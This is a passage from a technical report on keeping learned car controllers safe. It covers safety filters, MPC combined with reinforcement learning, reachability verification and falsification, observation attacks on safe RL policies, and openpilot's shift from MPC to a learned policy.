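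The guarantee depends on choosing a good margin. Suppose the designer uses only the distance to the obstacle as the margin and lets it shrink by at most 20% per 0.1-second step. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, so the filter allows a constant speed until the obstacle is 10 m away. By then the car would hit the obstacle at 17 m/s even under full braking, and soon no command satisfies the condition.

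Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, show that this problem affects many barrier filters for cars, because they constrain only the next step and ignore how hard the car can brake. They instead predict what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its own route. They use the smallest clearance in that prediction as the margin, and let it shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. Emergency braking always satisfies this condition for all limits at once, so the lane limits cannot conflict with the limits on clearance from other vehicles.

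### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter also looks for a way out, but it optimises the backup plan instead of fixing it in advance. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) solve a problem of this form at every step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,u_i),\quad H(s_i)\le0,\quad s_N\in\mathcal S_f,$$

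together with the actuator limits. The constraints are those of MPC, including a terminal set $\mathcal S_f$ in which the car can stay safe. The objective contains no tracking error. It only measures how far the first command departs from the policy's. If some admissible plan starts with the policy's command, the filter applies that command unchanged.

In the braking example, suppose the policy wants to hold 20 m/s and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. At 42 m from the obstacle, holding speed for one step leaves 40 m, just enough to stop, so the filter accepts the command. At 41 m it would leave 39 m, which is too little. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, distinguishes three ways to respond:

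- **Action replacement** discards the unsafe command and applies a safe one, such as full braking at 5 m/s².
- **Action projection** moves the command to the nearest safe one, here braking at about 2.5 m/s².
- **Action masking** lets the policy choose only among safe commands in the first place, here braking at between 2.5 and 5 m/s².

Barrier filters and predictive filters both use projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. This keeps the change to the policy's command small, but the nearest safe command can be a poor choice when the policy has several options. Suppose a policy gives a 60% probability to passing an obstacle on the left and 40% to passing on the right, but the left is blocked. A filter that corrects only the leftward command may stop the car. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead compares the safe trajectory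 with the policy's whole probability distribution, so the car can pass on the right.

### Three tests of filters on cars

Tearle and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experimental test of a predictive safety filter on a fast, strongly nonlinear vehicle, using a 1:28-scale car on a track 0.8 m wide. The filter predicted the car's motion 0.75 seconds ahead, in 60 steps at 80 steps a second. Its terminal set contained states from which a simple controller could keep following the centre line.

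In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick and, after a normal start, deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter passed the early commands almost unchanged, then corrected both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track. In the second experiment, a neural network learned to imitate an MPC racing controller while driving the real car. The filter intervened several times in the first round of training, but by the fifth it made almost no large corrections. Tearle and colleagues published maps of the corrections but did not report how many there were or give lap times with and without the filter, so it is unknown how much the filter slowed the car.

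The theory also did not fully cover this test. The track edge and the terminal set were soft constraints, so that the solver would always find a solution. The terminal set was valid for bends of constant curvature, but not strictly valid for the change from one bend to the next. Tearle and colleagues ran 1,000 numerical searches for a counterexample and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof.

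*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) studied drifting, in which the car follows a bend with its rear tyres sliding. The policy chose an estimate of the road's friction and the curvature that a separate MPC controller should follow. The filter corrected only the curvature. In simulation, adding the filter lowered the average lateral deviation by 26% and the average heading error by 42%, probably because its limits on both errors kept the car near the path. Training with the filter took 19 hours 15 minutes instead of 16 hours 43 minutes, and the car held its target speed slightly less well.

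However, this filter did not keep the lateral error below its 1.5 m limit. Early in training it corrected the policy heavily, yet errors still grew to 5 m, the point at which a run ended. The filter predicted only ten steps, had no terminal set, and assumed that speed, sideslip and yaw rate would stay constant. None of these simplifications is safe for a car that has lost its drift. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time. That would be risky, because the complete system's root mean square lateral error rose from 0.13 m on the training track to between 0.26 and 0.39 m on three new ones, although it still beat the MPC planner on all three.

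In April 2026, Dallas and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute tested a learned filter on a full-size car. In principle, the best margin for each state can be calculated exactly, assuming the car responds as well as possible from then on, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their model had eight, so they trained a network to approximate the margin. Because dangerous examples are scarce, they trained it on calculated trajectories that only just stay on the track.

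The car drove on an oval with bends of 12 m radius and track edges 3 m either side of the centre line. A human driver supplied the commands, so the experiment tested the filter but not a learned policy. On the straights, the filter mostly left the driver's commands unchanged, and the car reached 13.5 m/s. Following the centre line through a bend at that speed would require a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², about one and a half times gravity. Before the bends, the filter cut the motor torque by more than 1,200 Nm and the car slowed to 9.7 m/s, which reduced the required acceleration to 7.8 m/s². Near the track edges, the filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 rad, on a car with a steering range of 0.71 rad.

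The car stayed on the track throughout. In one bend the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the driver's unfiltered commands the car left the track. Dallas and colleagues report the size of the filter's corrections but not how often it made them, and they did not measure lap times without the filter.

In simulations with a small network and short training, the filter's failure rate was 0.66 with ordinary sampling and 0.30 with the new examples. Longer training reduced it to 0.08 at best. When training had to cover the next 6 seconds, the rate was still 0.36 with the new examples after 70,000 rounds. A filter that fails in 8% of simulated cases may help a driver, but it does not provide the barrier theory's guarantee, because that requires a valid margin and the network only approximates one.

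### Filtering in training or only in use

If a designer adds a filter after training, the policy may meet situations it has rarely seen, because it has learned what happens after its own commands and the filter applies different ones. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations, and proposes training on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths.

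Training with the filter avoids this mismatch and prevents accidents while the policy learns, but it can hide the policy's mistakes. In the braking example at 41 m, the filter turns every proposal gentler than braking at 2.5 m/s² into the same command, which earns the same reward. The policy therefore can't learn from the reward that braking at 2 m/s² is closer to safe than accelerating. If the filter later fails or an engineer removes it, the policy may still propose acceleration.

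Xu and colleagues therefore deduct reward in proportion to each correction. The penalty should teach the policy to propose commands that the filter accepts, which would make the policy safer when the filter is off. With the filter running, the simulated cars had no collisions while learning to drive on a new map, whereas ordinary training would have let them learn by crashing.

The designer must also decide which command the learning algorithm should credit with the reward. Suppose the policy proposes no braking and the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². The update can credit the proposal with the resulting reward, credit it with that reward minus a penalty, or credit the filter's braking instead. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the last option suits methods that learn from stored experience better than PPO, which is designed for actions drawn from its current policy.

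Some training systems use a cruder filter that ends the run. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trains a racing policy on the car itself and stops a run when the car's heading differs too much from the reference. The permitted difference grows after each successful lap and shrinks after the car crosses the track boundary. This keeps the car from heading towards the barriers but does not guarantee that it stays on the track.

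Another option is to put the barrier condition into the reward and train without a filter. In *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), the best policy trained this way would have needed a correction of 1.3% from a later filter, compared with 10.0% for a policy trained on distance and 1.9% for one trained on time to collision. This measure favours the barrier reward, because the filter checks the same kind of condition that the reward contains.

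Xu and colleagues counted collisions instead, and found that the benefit depends on how far ahead the condition looks. They trained ten policies with each of three rewards and drove them without a filter:

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Barrier with predicted braking | 0.05 | 0.59 |

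With all three, the cars reached their destinations at a similar rate on the training map. Predicted braking made the policies much safer, but on a new map they still collided more than once every 2 km, so a policy that has learned the condition still needs it checked during the drive. Xu and colleagues report no collisions on either map with the filter switched on, even for policies they had deliberately left half-trained.

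### Benchmarks of provably safe learning

A reinforcement learning method is provably safe if it carries out only actions that a verified safety model classifies as safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found 47 works on such methods among 620 search results and compared the main approaches on a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor. Action replacement, the simplest of the three, performed better than projection and masking.

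The reason may be exploration. Projection turns every unsafe proposal into a command on the edge of the safe set, so the policy tries those commands far more often than others. Drawing the replacement at random from the safe set spreads the trials more evenly, which helps learning but would make a car unpleasant to ride in. With a fixed emergency manoeuvre as the replacement, the car may switch abruptly from normal driving to full braking. Xu and colleagues chose projection to avoid this.

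The benchmark tasks also leave out other road users, who are the hardest part of driving. No filter can guarantee that nobody will drive into the car, so designers often prove a weaker property, legal safety, which excludes collisions that other road users make unavoidable. Moving obstacles also complicate predictive filters, because a stopping place that is safe now may not be safe later. The survey reports no known straightforward way to keep the safety proof valid in that case.

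### A policy inside the optimiser

In their survey, Reiter and colleagues describe three main ways to combine MPC with reinforcement learning. MPC can act as a teacher, as it did for the miniature car's network. It can help estimate the value of a state. It can also form part of the policy, with a network supplying some of its inputs and the optimiser computing the command.

A solver that starts from its previous plan can get stuck in a local minimum, for example by staying on the same side of an obstacle. A learned policy can help by proposing a different starting point, as in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025). The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) posted the paper in December 2025, but it dates from a 2023 conference. At each step, the system simulates the policy over the planning horizon, approximates the constraints around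 the resulting trajectory and solves the optimisation problem. This trajectory only determines where the solver searches, and the solver does not have to follow it.

They trained the policy with state-dependent multipliers, as Ma and colleagues had proposed, and ran 1,000 simulated motorway drives with each controller. The table gives the share that ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road:

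| Traffic | Policy alone | MPC alone | MPC with the policy's trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, cars about 25 m apart | 30.8% | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| Dense, cars about 15 m apart | 54.0% | 78.8% | 35.3% |

The learned policy combined with MPC was safer than either alone. In light traffic, the combination also drove closest to the target speed of 25 m/s. The gain over MPC alone is far too large to be due to chance, and it supports the idea that a policy can guide the optimiser to better solutions.

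But a controller that fails in a fifth of drives is far from safe, and the optimiser did not strictly enforce the constraints. Fischer and colleagues had added slack to the collision constraints so that a solution always existed, which meant the solver could return a plan that ended in a collision. MPC alone failed about twice as often as the policy in light traffic, which suggests that its design was weak. It drove faster than the policy in both kinds of traffic, so the penalty for slack may have been too low compared with the penalty for missing the target speed. Fischer and colleagues do not separate this from other possible causes, such as wrong predictions about the other cars.

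A network can also set the weights in the MPC cost. In the oval-track simulations by Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, this tracked the reference more accurately than a network that produced the commands directly. With hard constraints, the weights change how the car drives within the limits but not the limits. With soft constraints, a network that can also change the penalty can weaken the limits. In the earlier example with a reference line 1 m beyond the road edge, a linear penalty of weight 2 kept the car on the road. If a network lowered the weight to 1, the optimiser would plan a path 50 cm over the edge.

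One precaution is to let the policy select only from a catalogue of weight sets that engineers have optimised in advance, as in an earlier system described by Zhou and colleagues. The system loses some flexibility, but engineers can test every set before anyone drives with it.

### Does the model problem come back?

The main objection to both arrangements is that they bring back hand-made models. A designer chooses a learned policy partly because such models miss some of the car's behaviour, but the filter needs one, as well as an optimisation problem that has a solution. Reiter and colleagues write that MPC guarantees that the constraints hold with respect to a particular model, and the same applies to a filter.

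A filter with a wrong model can allow a collision even if it follows its rule correctly at every step. In the braking example, suppose the filter assumes braking at 5 m/s², but the road is damp and the car manages only 4 m/s². A filter that waits until the last moment brakes 40 m from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

Defenders of filters can reply that a filter depends less on its model than MPC does. An MPC controller uses its model for every command, so a model error affects tracking even when no limit is near. On Sabaa and Emam's hilly road, the missing slope term made MPC less accurate, while the policy's error hardly changed. A filter's model matters only where the filter might change the command. If the designer assumes braking at 4 m/s², the filter intervenes at 50 m instead of 40 m, but does nothing at 100 m. The model can therefore be crude, as long as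 it is adequate near the boundary and errs on the side of caution.

Some evidence suggests that adding a filter to a learned policy need not make it less accurate in ordinary driving. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), Sabaa and Emam added a simple filter, and the tracking error over 30 normal runs barely changed, from 0.387 to 0.386 m. The filter did not prevent every violation in runs with extreme starting conditions.

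The reply is much weaker near the limit of grip. Sagmeister and colleagues found that most simplified models became rapidly less accurate there, and that a modest error in tyre grip mattered far more than any simplification. A racing car spends much of its time near this limit, so its filter needs a good model almost all the time. The model also has to be accurate along the whole backup manoeuvre, so an accurate model of the dry road under the car is not enough if there is ice 30 m ahead.

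A larger safety margin can cover such errors only up to a point. To allow for ice everywhere, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the filter would have to assume braking at about 1 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s would then take about 200 m, and the filter would intervene constantly in normal traffic. Robust MPC has the same trade-off, except that the filter's margin does not affect driving while the car is far from every limit.

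The part of the objection about solvers is easier to answer, because a filter needs only a safe solution, not the best one. Xu and colleagues first solve an approximate problem, then check the resulting command against the exact conditions. If the command fails, the filter tries to repair it up to three times. If it still fails, the filter applies emergency braking that was already verified as safe in the previous step. Similarly, a predictive filter can continue with its last valid backup plan if the solver doesn't find a new one. With hard constraints and a valid terminal set, a failed calculation reduces performance but not safety, provided the model is right.

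Xu and colleagues did not test that condition. Their simulator used the same equations as the filter, and all the cars shared their positions and routes without delay. In this setup, policies with the filter drove the routes of 1,264 recorded vehicles through a roundabout, covering 115 km without a collision. Their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers', so a strict filter need not slow traffic. Real brakes, late messages and drivers who don't share their positions and routes would weaken the guarantee.

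*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters* (2026) trains the filter with PPO to avoid needing the hand-made model. The reward penalises violations and large corrections, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves a command almost unchanged. Safety is again one weighted term among several, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to verify the trained filter separately.

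## Can a learned controller be proved safe, and how are its violations found?

A simulated drive tests a trained network from a single starting state, so even a million safe drives leave most starting states untested. Formal verification covers a set of starting states at once. An analyst supplies the network, a vehicle model and the limits, and a program tries to prove that no starting state in the set leads to a violation. Falsification searches for a drive that breaks a limit.

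### Reachability analysis

Most proofs for a network in a loop with a vehicle use reachability analysis, which calculates where the car could be at each time step. In the discrete-time version that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe, the program works as follows:

1. It starts from a set of possible states, such as every lateral error between −1 and 1 m.
2. It calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the set.
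3. It uses the vehicle model to find a set that contains every possible next state, allowing for disturbances up to a stated size.
4. It checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, it goes back to step 2 with the new set.

If the model is right and none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the car stays safe until the end of the period analysed. Each set contains every state the car can reach, but usually also some that it can't, so an overlap doesn't prove that the car can reach an unsafe state.

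Suppose a network corrects a lateral error $d$ by moving the car sideways at $u=-2d$ metres per second, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The next error is $d+0.1u=0.8d$, so the error shrinks by a fifth at every step. A crude analysis bounds the error and the output separately. If $d$ lies between −1 and 1, then $u$ lies between −2 and 2, and the analysis gives a range of −1.2 to 1.2 for the next error. This range is too wide because the analysis does not account for the correlation between error and output. The next error could reach 1.2 only if the output were +2 at an error of +1, but the network's output there is −2.

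Better tools bound the output by linear functions of the state. If the program can show that $u$ is always within 0.1 of $-2d$, the next error is at most $0.8|d|+0.01$. The largest possible error, in metres, then develops like this:

| Steps | True value | Separate bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 | 0.15 |

With separate bounds, the set crosses a road edge 5 m away at the ninth step, so the proof fails even though the car was never in danger.

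### Why the bounds loosen

Larger networks are harder to bound because they contain more nonlinear units. A common unit, the ReLU, leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If its input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best straight line above the function is 0.5 too high at zero. The next layer starts from these loose bounds and adds its own error. The program can instead treat positive and negative inputs as separate cases, which is exact, but 20 such units give about a million combinations. Akinwande and colleagues' algorithm, CLIPPER, splits a unit or a range of states only where it estimates that the bounds will improve most.

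Overestimates build up over time because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. CLIPPER also adds error by reporting each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. A square turned by 45 degrees, for example, needs a box of twice its area. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CLIPPER took 79 seconds to verify a small steered vehicle, while CORA, a tool that uses more flexible shapes, took 13 seconds.

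Starting from smaller sets gives tighter bounds, but the number of sets grows quickly. Halving the range of every variable produces 16 sets for a model with four variables and 4,096 for one with twelve. Another option is to shrink the network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) replaced a cruise controller's five layers of 20 neurons with two layers of five, and gave a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two networks. Using the smaller network cut the computing time from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds.

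### What current tools can verify

Every year, developers of verification tools run them on a shared set of problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, with four tools and 12 benchmark systems. Two of the systems resemble cars:

| Tool | Cruise control | Steered vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 3.2 s | verified in 8.0 s |
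| CROWN-Reach | verified in 2.9 s | verified in 10.5 s |
| immrax | verified in 0.1 s | no result |
| JuliaReach | verified in 0.5 s | verified in 7.1 s |

In the cruise-control problem, a car at about 30 m/s follows another at about 32 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 m. The car in front starts to brake at 2 m/s². The tools proved that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 m at 30 m/s. By then the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s, so the proof does not cover the rest of its braking.

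In the other problem, a network with 500 neurons, trained to imitate MPC, must bring a simple vehicle to a target area in ten seconds. The tools proved that it does, but only for starting positions within a 5 cm square, headings within a range of about half a degree and speeds within a range of 0.01 m/s. Covering one square metre, ten degrees of heading and 1 m/s of speed in pieces of this size would take about 700,000 proofs. At 7 seconds each, they would take eight weeks of computing if every proof succeeded.

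None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the speed limit depends on distance. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the sets of reachable states that CORA computed grew too large to be useful. For a pole balanced on a cart, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, CORA succeeded only after each side of the set of starting states was shrunk to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the set's volume.

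The way a network is trained can make a safety proof much easier. Two networks steered the same simulated robot around an obstacle, one trained on single states, as is usual, and the other on sets of states. The proof took the verification tool CORA 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second.

A proof can also depend on timing. Three of the tools verified a pendulum controller assuming that each command stays fixed until the next one, 0.05 seconds later. immrax assumes that the command changes continuously, and under that assumption the same controller broke its limit. Akinwande and colleagues also list this limit as broken when the pendulum's motion is approximated in discrete steps. A proof for a car would have to use the timing of the car's real software.

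### A verified car that crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested whether such a proof holds on a physical vehicle. A network steered their one-tenth-scale racing car along hallways with right-angle bends using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The team trained 12 networks by reinforcement learning, six with DDPG and six with its more stable successor, TD3. Each network received data from 21 of the sensor's 1,081 beams.

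The proof had to show that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one bend. It assumed a kinematic bicycle model without sideways slip, a constant throttle giving about 2.4 m/s, and a start within a 20 cm strip. It also assumed that every beam returns the correct distance to the nearest wall. The program split the strip into pieces 2 or 5 mm wide and took one to two and a half hours to check an average piece. It spent only about a tenth of this time on the network and most of the rest working out which wall each beam could hit. Seven of the 12 networks passed. For the others, the program ran out of time or crashed.

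Ivanov and colleagues then drove each network ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without covers:

| Networks | Crashes with covers | Crashes without covers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 6 of 70 runs | 23 of 70 runs |
| 5 not verified | 5 of 50 runs | 21 of 50 runs |

Across all the networks, the crash rate rose from 9% to 37%. When a surface reflects a laser beam away, the sensor registers no obstacle in that direction, so the wall seems to have a gap. This violated the assumption that the measured distances were correct, and some networks steered into the wall. The crashes that remained with covers also came from sensor faults. The proofs were therefore valid only for the model, which did not include the fault that caused the crashes.

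Ivanov and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing five beams near the bend in simulation. One network that had been proved safe from every permitted start stayed safe in only 24% of runs, and two others in 75% and 83%. Attempts to train a network that could cope with missing beams failed.

With covers, verified and unverified networks crashed about equally often, so passing verification did not predict which networks would drive better. The difficulty of the proof was more informative. Two verified networks passed only after the program cut the starting strip into 2 mm pieces, which suggests that their steering was very sensitive to the input. Without covers, these two crashed in 18 of 20 runs, while the five that passed with 5 mm pieces crashed in 5 of 50.

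### A stability certificate for imitated MPC

Another approach is to train a network to imitate an MPC controller, then prove a property of the network with algebra instead of following sets of states. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) applies this approach to the steering of a small indoor vehicle.

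Ordinary imitation penalises the difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's, but the same difference can be harmless on a straight and serious in a bend. Vu and colleagues therefore also measure how much the total cost rises when MPC has to begin with the network's command and then plan the remaining steps as well as possible. After training, they let the network drive, record the states it reaches, and add MPC's commands for those states to the training data.

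The certificate concerns stability, meaning that the car eventually converges to its path. It uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of the car's distance from perfect tracking:

$$V(x)=x^{\top}Px,\qquad V(x_{k+1})<V(x_k)\ \text{ for every } x_k\ne0.$$

The vector $x$ contains the lateral error, the heading error and their rates of change. Training searches for a suitable matrix $P$. To keep the algebra manageable, the proof treats each nonlinear unit in the network as an arbitrary function whose slope lies between 0 and 1. If $V$ falls for all such functions, it also falls for the network.

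The certificate does not include constraints. For example, if $V=d^2+\dot d^2$, where $d$ is the lateral error in metres, a car 1 m from its path and moving outwards at 2 m/s has $V=5$. When it later comes to rest 2 m from the path, $V$ has fallen to 4. With a road edge 1.5 m from the path, the car has left the road without violating the stability condition. Even MPC has only soft limits on the car's state here, although its limits on steering angle and steering rate are hard.

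The proof also covers a simpler system than the one on the track. It uses a linear model with a fixed speed, no bends and no steering limit, and a network that depends only on the four error variables. The network on the vehicle has eight inputs, including the curvature ahead and the previous steering angle.

The certificate has a more basic problem. Its condition has to hold even if every unit has a slope of zero, and the network then makes no steering correction. A car driving parallel to its path, 1 m to one side, would stay there, and $V$ would not fall. The published condition therefore can't be satisfied for this vehicle model. Vu and colleagues nevertheless report that all six of their networks satisfied it, so their figures must come from a different calculation or contain an error.

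The driving results don't depend on the certificate. The best network had a root mean square lateral error of 3.88 cm, compared with 4.15 cm for MPC, and its steering changed by 2.0 degrees per step, compared with 6.4 for MPC. Training on states the network itself had reached lowered the lateral error for all three training objectives. The network whose steering was closest to MPC's tracked less accurately than MPC, at 4.66 cm, which supports Vu and colleagues' argument for measuring the consequences of a command. However, the vehicle drove at only 0.15 m/s, about a tenth of walking pace, and Vu and colleagues do not report how many runs the averages cover. A 3 mm difference at that speed is weak evidence of how the controllers would compare in a car on a road.

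### Searching for a violation

Falsification needs only a simulator, so it works with networks of any size and equally well with MPC. With $H$ again positive whenever the car breaks a limit, the search looks for the starting state $s_0$ and disturbances $w_k$ that make the worst moment of the drive as bad as possible:

$$\max_{s_0,\,w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}}\ \max_{0\le k\le T} H(s_k).$$

A positive result is a counterexample. When a drive is safe, the value of $H$ still guides the search, for example from a drive that clears an obstacle by 1 m to one that clears it by 50 cm. Random sampling does not use this information. If one in 100,000 starting states leads to a violation, a thousand random drives have only a 1% chance of finding one.

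Some violations are easy to find. In the verification competition, JuliaReach started an aircraft model from the highest permitted value of every variable and showed that the aircraft left its safe region within seven control steps. CORA runs random simulations first, then repeats any failing run with reachability analysis, because a simulator's rounding errors could produce a violation that isn't real.

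Counterexamples are also useful for training, since ordinary training produces few violations to learn from. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses them to train ship controllers to follow traffic rules. Its evaluation separates out encounters in which a rule applies, because a ship that meets no other ships automatically complies with the rules about them.

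Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, record the state just before each violation in training, define a small region around it, and start some later runs inside these regions. For a mobile robot, they also use verification to calculate what share of a region still leads to unsafe commands. This share is more informative than a single counterexample, which doesn't show how many others there are.

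### Misleading observations

A search can also change what the policy observes without changing the car's real state. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. Suppose a policy has learned to brake at the last possible moment, and its sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 1 m, or 2.5%. The car starts braking 39 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 3 m/s.

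Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, show why training with a cap on expected cost tends to produce such policies. If breaking the cap would earn more reward, the best permitted policy uses the whole cap and has no margin left for errors. They also derive a limit on the damage from one misleading observation:

$$\text{increase in expected cost}\ \le\ 2\,C_m\,\epsilon\,L\,\bigl[\,p_s+\gamma/(1-\gamma)\,\bigr].$$

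$\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the observation, and $L$ measures how strongly the policy's choice of action responds to it. $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability that any action leads directly to an unsafe state. With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $p_s=0.1$, $C_m=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the cost can rise by up to 2, which is a fifth of the limit if the cap is 10. Almost all of this increase comes from the second term, which covers the rest of the drive. A policy that responds less strongly to its inputs has a smaller $L$, so a changed observation can raise its cost by less.

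One of the attacks that Liu and colleagues propose chooses observations that raise the policy's reward. The best permitted policy already earns the most reward possible within the cost cap, so any attack that raises its reward must also push its cost over the cap. An engineer who monitors only reward, such as progress along the road, would see an improvement.

An attacker can make a learned controller less safe without access to its network. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used only 20 recorded safe drives per policy and a simulator of the same task. From these they trained a substitute policy, a model of the motion and an estimate of which states are unsafe, which they used to calculate small changes to the real policy's observations. They tested the attack at three strengths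 on each of four simulated car and drone tasks and one road map. In 12 of the 15 cases, it caused a higher safety cost than any other attack with equally limited access. In seven of those 12, it was also more harmful than attacks that used the policy's own critics. The policies for the four car and drone tasks had already been trained with a method meant to make them robust.

Penalising the policy for large changes in output after small changes in input reduced the damage from attacks. Training on attacked observations gave inconsistent protection. Fan and colleagues point out that total cost can understate an attack, because a car that crashes after ten steps has less time to accumulate violations than one that keeps clipping the kerb. They therefore also report violations per step and episodes that end early.

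Attacks can also build up over several steps. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains an attacker to plan a sequence of small changes, and describes a drive in which the policy brakes correctly until a final misleading observation makes it accelerate. With part of the paper's defence added, the policy keeps braking and avoids the collision.

Deliberate attacks are worst cases, and random sensor noise of the same size usually does less harm. But ordinary faults can still be dangerous, since reflections alone quadrupled the racing car's crash rate.

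### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no violation, one may still exist, because the search used one method, a limited amount of computing, and only the situations it could generate. A search that repeatedly alters the worst drive found so far to make it worse can get stuck, for example by refining close passes on the left of an obstacle when the collisions happen on the right. The statistical bound for independent random drives doesn't apply to a directed search, which chooses each drive based on earlier ones. A designer can gain some confidence in the search by planting known faults in the controller and checking that the search finds them.

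A search that finds a violation proves that the simulated controller can break the limit, but it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary driving. The violation may need a rare combination of events, or it may come from an error in the simulator.

A search cannot find a failure that its simulator leaves out. The proof for the verified racing cars ruled out every violation in the original model, so a search over starting positions in that model would have found none. Yet one of those cars crashed in all ten of its runs in the uncovered hallway.

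## What do cars already on the road show?

On public roads, a controller encounters faults and situations that nobody thought to simulate. Two learned systems, comma.ai's openpilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), already drive there in large numbers. The consumer versions of both are Level 2, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. openpilot is more informative because its code is public, so anyone can see which decisions a network makes and which still follow hand-written rules.

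### How a network replaced MPC in openpilot

openpilot runs on a windscreen device with cameras and sends its commands through the car's own steering and cruise-control electronics. On some models it controls both steering and speed. On others it only steers, and the factory cruise control handles following and braking, as the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论 explains in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026).

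In older versions of openpilot, a network predicted the path a human driver would take, which usually started from a different position or speed than the car's own. MPC then calculated a feasible trajectory from the car's actual state to the predicted one. In the release notes *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai describes removing MPC in stages. For steering, the company first removed it from the car but kept it in training, where it calculated the actions that the network had to imitate. With version 0.10, in 2025, comma.ai removed it from training as well, and also stopped using it to control speed in the optional Experimental mode. One reason was that MPC needed careful tuning to avoid being too timid or too aggressive.

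A world model took over MPC's role in training. This is a large network, trained on recorded drives, that predicts what the cameras would show after a given command. During training it also receives images from later in the drive, which help it predict the actions that would bring the car back to the path the human took. The driving policy learns to reproduce those actions. Since version 0.11, in 2026, the world model has also generated the training video. According to *openpilot 0.11*, it has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (almost five years) of driving video. comma.ai adds random errors to the steering, acceleration, actuator lag and road slope in these simulated drives, much like domain randomisation.

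This is imitation learning, so safety enters the training through examples of human driving. Neither set of release notes describes a safety cost or a cap on violations. Without these, even perfect training would not give the guarantees of a CMDP.

According to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an independent study of the software, the network outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. A conventional feedback controller converts these into steering and acceleration commands 100 times a second. The low-level controller is therefore still hand-designed, and the network has replaced the MPC that used to prepare the controller's reference.

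In 2026 comma.ai added an automatic test of how well cars track this reference. At 20 and 30 mph, openpilot commands a lateral acceleration that swings to 1 m/s² on each side every two seconds, then compares the command with the car's response. A Tesla Model Y followed the command closely, but a limit on steering rate prevented a Kia EV6 from doing so, and no choice of policy would remove the resulting tracking error.

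Speed control in openpilot's Chill mode still relies on a hand-designed rule for following the car ahead. The 2024 code in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* used MPC for speed, together with a separate rule that restricts acceleration in bends:

$$a_{\text{long}}\le\sqrt{a_{\text{total}}^2-a_{\text{lat}}^2}.$$

The rule has the same form as the friction circle. For example, if total acceleration is limited to 2 m/s² and lateral acceleration is 1.6 m/s², the car may speed up at no more than 1.2 m/s². In a comment beside the rule, a programmer warns that its formula for lateral acceleration is incorrect and should use the vehicle model, so hand-written limits can contain model errors too.

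### Fixed limits in separate code

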